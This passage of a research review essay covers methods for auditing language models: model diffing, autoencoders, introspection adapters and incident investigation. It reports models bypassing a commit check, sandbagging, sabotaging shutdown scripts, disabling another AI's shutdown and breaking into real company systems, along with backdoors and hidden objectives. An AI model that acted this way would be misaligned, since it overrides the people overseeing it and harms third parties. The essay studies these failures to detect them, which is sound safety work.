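The most likely explanation for the crosscoder's low score is that it never trained properly. Kumar describes the score as barely better than random, but it is much worse. A feature active on a random 5% of the prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08, and the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored well below that. The crosscoder was trained on only 250,000 tokens, about one eight-hundredth of what Kassem and colleagues used, and with the old sparsity penalty. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that crosscoders can't isolate a backdoor, though it is good evidence that a dictionary of differences can.

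Kumar also picked the best feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to recognise the right feature among thousands.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues ran the insecure-code experiments described earlier, in which GPT-4o also came to say that AIs should enslave humans. They called the broader change *emergent misalignment* because the training data contained no request for it. This change is a useful test of model diffing because someone who knew only the subject of the training data would predict a change in the model's code but not in its character.

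Later in 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of the misalignment by using a feature dictionary to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much more active they had become, then steered with the top ones. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made such answers rarer.

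Kassem and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the directions that control emergent misalignment exist before fine-tuning but become reliably active only afterwards. This supports the persona selection model, in which training shifts weight towards a character the network could already simulate. A search for new features would have missed the most important one, which Wang and colleagues found by measuring how much the activity of existing features had increased.

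Delta-Crosscoder found that, in emergently misaligned models, one of the strongest features for steering was active on sexualised role play, manipulation and risky investments, and another on apologies and refusals. The first feature may not be purely a persona. Some such models became misaligned through training on risky financial advice, so the feature could combine a bad character with the subject of the training data. If it is a persona, it should also control misalignment in models trained on unrelated subjects, such as bad medical advice.

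Another explanation is that safety training suppresses harmful features, and any further training weakens the suppression. If so, harmless fine-tuning should also make those features somewhat more active. To test this, researchers need a third model, fine-tuned on harmless data in the same format. The models trained on prompts that asked for insecure code received just as much further training and did not turn malicious, which is evidence that weakened suppression isn't the full explanation.

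The comparison is useful even when the training data is known, because the effect of a bad example depends on the examples around it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned an open model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, each with a prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before training. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the data, the rate under the grading prompt rose to 16%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt stayed the same.

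They explain this with a simple regression model. When the training data contains only bad examples, the coding task and the grading prompt always occur together, and training tends to link the bad behaviour to the task. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the bad behaviour, leads training to link the behaviour to the grading prompt instead, and the prompt can then trigger it on other questions. A comparison of the two models on ordinary text could easily miss this, because that text doesn't contain the grading prompt. As with Diff Mining's colour words, the result depends on which text researchers give both models.

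### Comparing neuron by neuron

Dictionaries take a lot of compute to train and introduce their own errors, so Shone and Dunlap compared neurons instead. An MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. Each neuron keeps its layer and index after fine-tuning, so there is no need to match features between the models. The approach depends on neurons being interpretable. Shone and Dunlap argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. They found that fine-tuning mostly reuses neurons for functions they acquired in pre-training, which matches the toxic persona result.

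The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) describes how they tested whether this helps an auditor. They collected 68 small sets of added weights, each of which modifies a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 contained a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or an assumption about the user's gender, and ten were clean controls. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor without being told what any model had learned. It audited each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools:

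| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| Model outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. No prompt in the audit mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. Steering along the directions that had changed most still gave the largest single gain, so much of the benefit comes from comparing the models rather than from the neurons. Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using descriptions of what each model had learned.

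Shone and Dunlap also compared models before and after "unlearning", a kind of fine-tuning meant to remove dangerous knowledge. On 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

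Examining the neurons revealed how the training had hidden the answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity worked like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the computation. In others, the answer formed in the middle layers and was then suppressed near the output by neurons that are active on all text, whose activity had grown 3 to 50 times stronger, sometimes more. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the about 460,000 neurons to their original state brought some correct answers back to first place. For two unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of correct answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice scores would have recorded a disposition as gone when the training had only blocked it.

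### Test models that are too easy to read

Most of these successes come from models fine-tuned on one narrow subject. Minder and colleagues suspect that the clear traces in such models come from overfitting, in which a model learns its limited training data too closely. When they mixed ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data, most of the traces disappeared. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models that received broader training, such as the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

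Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained in each quirk in seven ways, including fine-tuning on example conversations, fine-tuning on documents that imply the quirk, and training on pairs of better and worse answers. In the most realistic version, they altered part of the data for the model's original preference training, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else at that stage.

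A stronger quirk is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often when triggered, and checked that it almost never appeared otherwise. The methods for reading the models' internals still gave very different results from one version to another. Quirks from the realistic version were often harder to find than the rest. They were usually much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Otherwise, no training method consistently produced the models that were easiest or hardest to read, so discounting every result by the same amount can't correct for the problem.

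The 75% success rate in the neuron audit probably depends on this too, since most publicly available model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning. Diff Mining still worked when the fine-tuning data was diluted with twice as much ordinary text. But a flaw that develops over months of mixed training is harder to detect than any of these, and nobody knows what detection rate to expect.

### Dispositions that were there before

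A comparison also can't reveal what both models have in common. Suppose a model learned from its pre-training text to flatter people who sound important, and fine-tuning didn't change that tendency. The token probabilities, activations and neurons behind it would be the same before and after, so every method would show no difference, however strong the tendency is.

Behaviour can also change a great deal when the mechanism has hardly changed. In the gate described earlier, a behaviour occurs when r = b + w·g is above zero. If fine-tuning raises b from −0.1 to 0.1, the behaviour goes from never occurring to always occurring when the detector is off, although b has changed by only 0.2. A comparison might detect that small change, but the mechanism that produces the behaviour was already in the base model, and researchers would have to study it there. Kassem and colleagues partly allow for this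 by steering the base model with the features they find, which shows whether it could already produce the behaviour.

The choice of baseline determines which dispositions a comparison can find. Comparing an assistant with the text predictor it came from covers everything that later training taught it, which may be too much to read. Comparing it with the previous release gives a shorter list of differences but leaves out every flaw the two releases share. A developer who only compared each release with the one before it could approve every change and never examine a tendency that the first release already had.

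## Auditing a model for behaviours nobody has named

To find a flaw that every release of a model shares, someone has to examine the model by itself, often without knowing what to look for. In an *alignment audit*, the auditor tries to find out what is wrong with a model without a list of suspected traits, so they first have to think of a behaviour to test for.

It is also hard to tell whether an audit was any good. If the auditors find nothing, the model may be sound or they may have looked in the wrong places, and with an ordinary model nobody knows which. Researchers therefore run *blind auditing games*, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The first team can then check the other teams' answers.

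### A planted objective and its many symptoms

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe how it was trained. It first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases. These range from harmless ones, like a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, like an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to hide that it was doing so. The Llama model with 52 false beliefs in the Diff Mining test is a replica of this one.

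Four teams of human auditors looked for the flaw, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game allowed either black-box access, where auditors can only converse with the model, or white-box access, where they can also examine its internals. Four teams are too few to show how much white-box access helps.

Marks and Treutlein's team described the flaw as a hidden objective to please reward models. But an auditor who talks to the model sees separate odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, asking for a tip, or writing code that breaks the usual conventions. A map of dispositions could list each of these correctly without mentioning reward models. Describing them as an objective adds the claim that one belief about reward models connects them. Researchers can test this claim because, if it is right, the model should also tend to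 act on the five biases it read about but was not trained to act on.

### Putting activations into words

*Natural language autoencoders*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produce hypotheses without a question from the auditor. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and take the activation h at one token, from a middle-to-late layer.
2. Insert h into the prompt of the *verbaliser*, a copy of the model, in the place of a special token. The verbaliser writes an explanation z of at most about 500 tokens.
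3. Give only z to the *reconstructor*, a second copy that stops at the layer h came from. It produces a guess, ĥ.
4. Compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write explanations that led to small errors.

This error doesn't depend on whether z is readable, so the two copies could develop a code that people can't understand. To prevent that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting style. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, compared with 30% to 40% after training on the summaries alone. Translating an explanation into French or rewording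 it reduced accuracy only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A probe could have confirmed that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, but only if someone had thought to test for that.

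### Unspoken recognition of tests

The researchers also estimated how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a grader look for signs that the model thought it was being tested. One such explanation was enough to mark the transcript. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude for coding, the method marked 2, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% rate as the noise floor.

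The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In ordinary chats with users, the rate was under 1%.

The noise floor is uncertain, because 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The result for SWE-bench is well above that range, but a rate of 6% or 7% would fall within it. The rates also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, 50 explanations per transcript would produce a false alarm in about 5% of transcripts, and 500 would produce one in about 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

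To check the measure, they changed things that ought to affect whether the model recognises a test. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. The rewritten prompts are the better check because steering adds a signal about tests to the activations, and a verbaliser that reads those activations could mention tests even if the model made no use of the signal.

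### An agent plays the auditing game

To test whether autoencoders help an auditor, the same researchers replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the original game. The agent could question the flawed Haiku model and use different combinations of tools. It won if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited biases in reward models.

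Without access to the training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical winning run, it provoked a quirk, such as chocolate in a recipe, and found explanations that connected the quirk to known reward-model biases. The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect the quirks it found, and did not help it find significantly more of them.

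The choice of layer favoured the autoencoder because the researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Output from autoencoders at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the flaw would have had no reason to prefer the earlier layer. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, though they calibrated the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand.

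A developer could make up for the low success rate by running the agent many times. If each run had an independent 13% chance of succeeding, 20 runs would produce at least one correct report about 94% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones. Searching the training data can be much easier. When the agent could search only the pre-training documents, it often found the invented Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing.

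### When the verbaliser invents things

A verbaliser is a language model, and it sometimes makes things up. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. A reader can catch that error by checking the passage, but has no text to check when an explanation attributes a deceptive thought to the audited model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model judge which claims about the input text were true. Claims about the text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. In one test, a rigged tool returned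 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and a separate trace of its features supported this.

These rules of thumb come from claims about the text, so they may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training signal causes the problem. A good reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation, but the explanation can still be wrong about what the activation does.

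*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one published autoencoder, using the autoencoder's own reconstructor as the judge. An explanation won a comparison if its reconstruction was closer to the real activation than its rival's. The verbaliser's explanations beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against rivals that differed only in a single false claim, they won 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. But the test assumes that the original explanations are true. If some were already wrong on the point that Denamganaï changed, this would also push the result towards 50%.

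Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the invented details worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased as explanations became more useful. It proposes training on the range of activations that fit an explanation instead of a single one. This limited the increase in three model families.

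Explanations are easier to trust when researchers know the right answer. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each fine-tuned model and had a verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

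### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* translates activations into words without training a second language model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, now or later. They measure how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer at that position and every later one, t′. Then they average over positions and a thousand prompts:

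J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ].

Multiplying an activation by the matrix J_ℓ translates it into the final layer's terms. The model's own output matrix W then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)).

The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J_ℓ and treats the activation as if it already came from the final layer. The example in Neuronpedia's online demonstration, *Jacobian lens*, is the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A model can answer "eight" without writing its reasoning, and the lens is meant to reveal intermediate steps such as "spider".

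In the flawed Haiku model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version without the planted objective, and the logit lens found neither in the flawed model. This supports the idea that something connects the model's quirks, because the words appear even when the model shows no quirk. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to count, whereas an auditor would have had to pick them out from a list of mostly ordinary words such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

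The other test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When the model began to answer an ordinary request for a credit-card validator, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Such words had already appeared after the model trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The lens may therefore reveal what a model has read about as well as what it tends to do.

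*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the lens will be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, with many false positives and some important omissions. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both models are old and very small, so the result is weak evidence about Claude, but it is a good reason to test the lens on each new model before relying on it.

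### Training models to describe their own flaws

An auditor can also ask the model what is wrong with it, but models describe their own behaviour unreliably and some have learned to conceal it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on that makes the answers more informative:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as adding mistakes when a user asks for spelling corrections. They made nearly 700 copies.
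2. Train a single *introspection adapter*, a small set of extra weights, across many of these copies, so that each copy describes its own behaviour when the adapter is attached.
3. Train the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions over invented ones.
4. Attach it to a new fine-tuned version of the same original model and ask about unusual behaviour.

On the Llama replica of the flawed Haiku model, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 biases in 100 questions, compared with 2 without it. The model had not been directly trained to act on one of those 16. We would expect this if a belief about reward models connects the behaviours, though the model might also have been repeating what it had read. The adapter never revealed the behaviours' common cause, which was that the model was trying to please reward models. The autoencoder in the Haiku game helped with the common cause but not with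 the individual behaviours.

Models with the adapter often describe behaviours they don't have, especially ones from the adapter's training data. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on models from another 2025 auditing game. These models deliberately underperformed on tests, and ten other methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their replies described some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of replies from models with unrelated flaws. One such reply therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming.

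Tendencies already present in the original model, which would include any flaw that every release shares, are also harder to find. The adapter reported two behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when fine-tuning had added them, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the original model already had them.

### Fifty-six flawed models

Finding out which auditing tools work in general requires testing them on more than one or two flawed models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It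 succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
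| Introspection adapter | 59% |

The helper model wrote many varied inputs, and without it the same three techniques worked no better than ordinary conversation. The introspection adapter's figure comes from Shenoy and colleagues, who report 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter's lead over the 58.0% reported in *AuditBench* is about one point.

Access to activations was less useful than a good prompting method. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools made the agent slightly worse.

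Text continuation did best partly because half the models had learned from documents, which a model can reproduce when it continues plain text. The technique succeeded more than 80% of the time on those models. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

Some tools provided good evidence that the agent didn't use well. In one case, dictionary features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The hidden behaviour was writing code that gave the right answers only for the test cases, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering also made models admit to misconduct they didn't engage in, and the agent wasted time investigating these false admissions. A more capable agent might do better with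 the same tools.

The scoring is also generous, because the agent gets ten guesses and knows there is a behaviour to find. A real auditor may be auditing a model with no serious flaw, and *AuditBench* doesn't measure how often its agent would report one anyway.

### Planted and natural flaws

Training a flaw into a model can also cause damage that changes how well the tools work. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 published models that concealed a simple decision rule, such as when to buy a car. The published versions were worse at chat than the original model, and their reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. Retraining on pairs of better and worse answers repaired much of this damage. The logit lens also became better at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities improved most, so damage can make a flaw harder to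 find as well as easier.

They then planted more realistic flaws in medical models: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. To keep these models close to the original, they mixed the two sets of weights:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_flawed.

In one model with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, while the model's medical accuracy and written reasoning moved back towards those of the original model.

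An automated auditor examined 163 of the medical models. Tools that used the models' internals helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Talking to a model worked best when the model's written reasoning mentioned its bias (a correlation of 0.79). The Jacobian lens showed more of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that were better at chat. There is therefore no simple way to convert a success rate on planted flaws into one for natural flaws.

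A verbaliser has helped explain at least one natural flaw, the Russian replies from Opus 4.6, which came from an accident in the training data. But somebody had already noticed that behaviour. Nobody knows how often auditors find natural flaws that no one has noticed, because the flaws they miss remain unknown and can't be counted.

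## Explaining a single harmful action

An investigator starts with something a model has already done, whereas an auditor looks for flaws before they do damage. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up a program, and the agent deletes the code that monitors its own actions. Google DeepMind frames the investigator's question as whether such a model was "scheming" or just "confused". The answer affects what the company should do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a simple filter, which holds destructive commands until a person approves them, should be enough for a confused model. A model deliberately undermining its monitoring would find a way around the filter.

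Habit is a third possibility, since the agent may cut slow code whenever someone asks for speed. The three explanations predict different results when the investigator changes the situation:

| Change | It wanted to escape monitoring | It habitually cuts slow code | It mistook the monitor for unused code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the monitoring code fast | Deletes it | Leaves it | Deletes it |
| Add a comment saying what the code does and who needs it | Deletes it | Deletes it | Leaves it |
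| Replace it with equally slow, documented code that monitors nothing | Leaves it | Deletes it | Leaves it |

The first two changes are enough to tell the explanations apart, and the third is a check. Real results are less clear because they come as rates and because a capable schemer would tend to act when its action could pass for a mistake.

The investigator also needs to find out what the model knew. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. An agent with a habit of cutting slow code may know that the user would object, so finding the habit doesn't settle whether the action was a mistake.

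### From one episode to a diagnosis

An investigation can go roughly like this:

1. Reproduce the action. This requires the full transcript and a copy of the files. If the agent dealt with outside services, a language model can imitate their replies.
2. Read the model's reasoning and list rival explanations, including dull ones.
3. Alter one factor at a time and compare how often the action occurs. Then alter several together.
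4. Resample the reasoning to find the point at which the action became likely.
5. Inspect the internals for anything that conflicts with the written reasoning.
6. State which explanation the results favour, how strongly, and what could still overturn it.

*Model Incrimination*, presented at ICML 2026, relies mainly on the second and third steps. Nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

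Altering factors together matters because a strong motive can hide the effect of a weaker one. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, had the open model Kimi K2.5 improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered this to 35%, and removing several possible motives at once lowered it to about 3%. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden changed the rate only after the stronger motives were removed. The model also disclosed the problem to the company's board 88% of the time but to landlords 11% of the time, a difference that a purely ethical motive would not explain.

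Resampling locates the steps in the reasoning that made a difference. The investigator keeps the reasoning up to some sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and counts how often it takes action A. The effect of sentence rᵢ is

P(A | r₁ … rᵢ) − P(A | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁).

If the action occurs in 20 of 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 70 of 100 from just after it, the sentence raised the action's probability by about 50 percentage points, give or take 12. A sentence that merely announces a decision has little effect, because the model would have taken the same action without it.

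A case of laziness in another open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, shows how much such methods can establish. The model was asked to add an automatic check to some code and commit the change, but existing errors in the code blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as a lazy model would. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never recommended leaving the errors, so it hadn't misunderstood the task. The investigators then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It never chose the narrower review more often after taking the shortcut. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence that the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes. They add that the model might have recognised the test or failed to understand it.

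### The shutdown that models resisted

The case of Gemini and the shutdown script, mentioned earlier, began with Palisade's finding that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, which looked like a wish to survive. CleanTechnica's *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (2025) quotes Palisade's researchers as reporting sabotage rates of up to 97%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep requesting maths problems until it received the message "Done", and then submit all its answers. On its third request, it learned that the next one would shut it down. A model that obeyed would therefore never submit anything. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made the next request immediately, and ran each version 1,000 times:

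| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The second version was ambiguous because the user had told the model to finish the maths and to allow a shutdown, but not which came first. In the other 16% of runs, the model sometimes tried to disable or rename the shutdown script, and sometimes only looked through the files. In all of these runs, it reasoned that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, over 500 runs each.

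Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may be due to another new instruction, which was to keep making requests. It was added because the model had sometimes interpreted accepting a shutdown as doing nothing. Also, even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

These results are good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in this environment, but weaker evidence against a mild one. The threat to wipe the model came with instructions under which it already complied every time, so a mild preference for survival could easily have had no visible effect. Adding the threat to the second version, where compliance could still fall, would have been a more sensitive test. In 89% of the non-compliant runs in the second version, Gemini also considered the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. If a model doubts that it will really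 be shut down, its behavior is little evidence of whether it minds.

One reader objected that ambiguous instructions were the wrong explanation. The reader argued that the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and that the same reasoning would lead a more capable system to resist shutdown for the sake of almost any goal. In the reader's view, explicit instructions only outweighed that reasoning. Someone replied that the model did reason this way about its current task, but that they saw no evidence it valued survival in general. Their disagreement depends largely on whether models will keep obeying priorities that developers state in plain words. If they do, resistance that comes from the current task is fairly easy to control. But if training on longer tasks strengthens such reasoning, developers would need an instruction for every harmful shortcut a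 model might discover.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of Palisade's results for the remaining twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. But the Gemini diagnosis does not cover every shutdown experiment. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had a friendly history with. The researchers said their prompts did not stress completing a task, so that behaviour needs its own investigation.

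### Four cybersecurity incidents

In 2026, Claude models caused real harm when they gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes what happened. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) recounts. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and published a fuller assessment in September.

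| Model | What it did | How it described its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database | The internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | The internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company |
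| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copying user data and deleting an account | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine after trying to quit the task | The machine belonged to the exercise |

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to two flaws: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

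Much of the evidence came from resampling, which suggested that Mythos 5 was neither simply confused nor determined to continue regardless. If it had simply been confused, signs that the internet was real should have made it stop. When such signs were added just before it committed to its plan, the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as it had without them. When a single line of output stated plainly that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so.

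This seems to be partly because the model tends to continue whatever it has begun, though a clear and recent instruction can interrupt it. A reminder to stay within the task's scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because Anthropic had told the model, but not the fresh copies, that there was no internet access. The results with added signs of reality are harder to excuse, because the model acknowledged that the systems might be real and acted anyway.

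The same test gave a different result for Opus 4.7. It already said that the company was real, so a business record confirming this barely changed its behaviour. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced its rate of engaging with the company from 69% to 23%, and the remaining engagement was mostly reading pages and data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. So its assumption that it had permission affected its behaviour, but it questioned that assumption in only 1.5% of reruns.

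The internal research model had seemed the encouraging case in July because it stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. At that rate, if each set of ten actions were independent, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. When Anthropic gave it an explicit way to quit without penalty, it abandoned the task every time, within four turns of losing its original target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a faulty setup kept it running. In both cases, a working way to quit might have prevented the harm.

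### What the internals added

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders and a *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" were active slightly more often when Mythos 5 called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text). In 44 of the 234 actions where the model mentioned a simulation, the autoencoders' explanations suggested that the environment was real.

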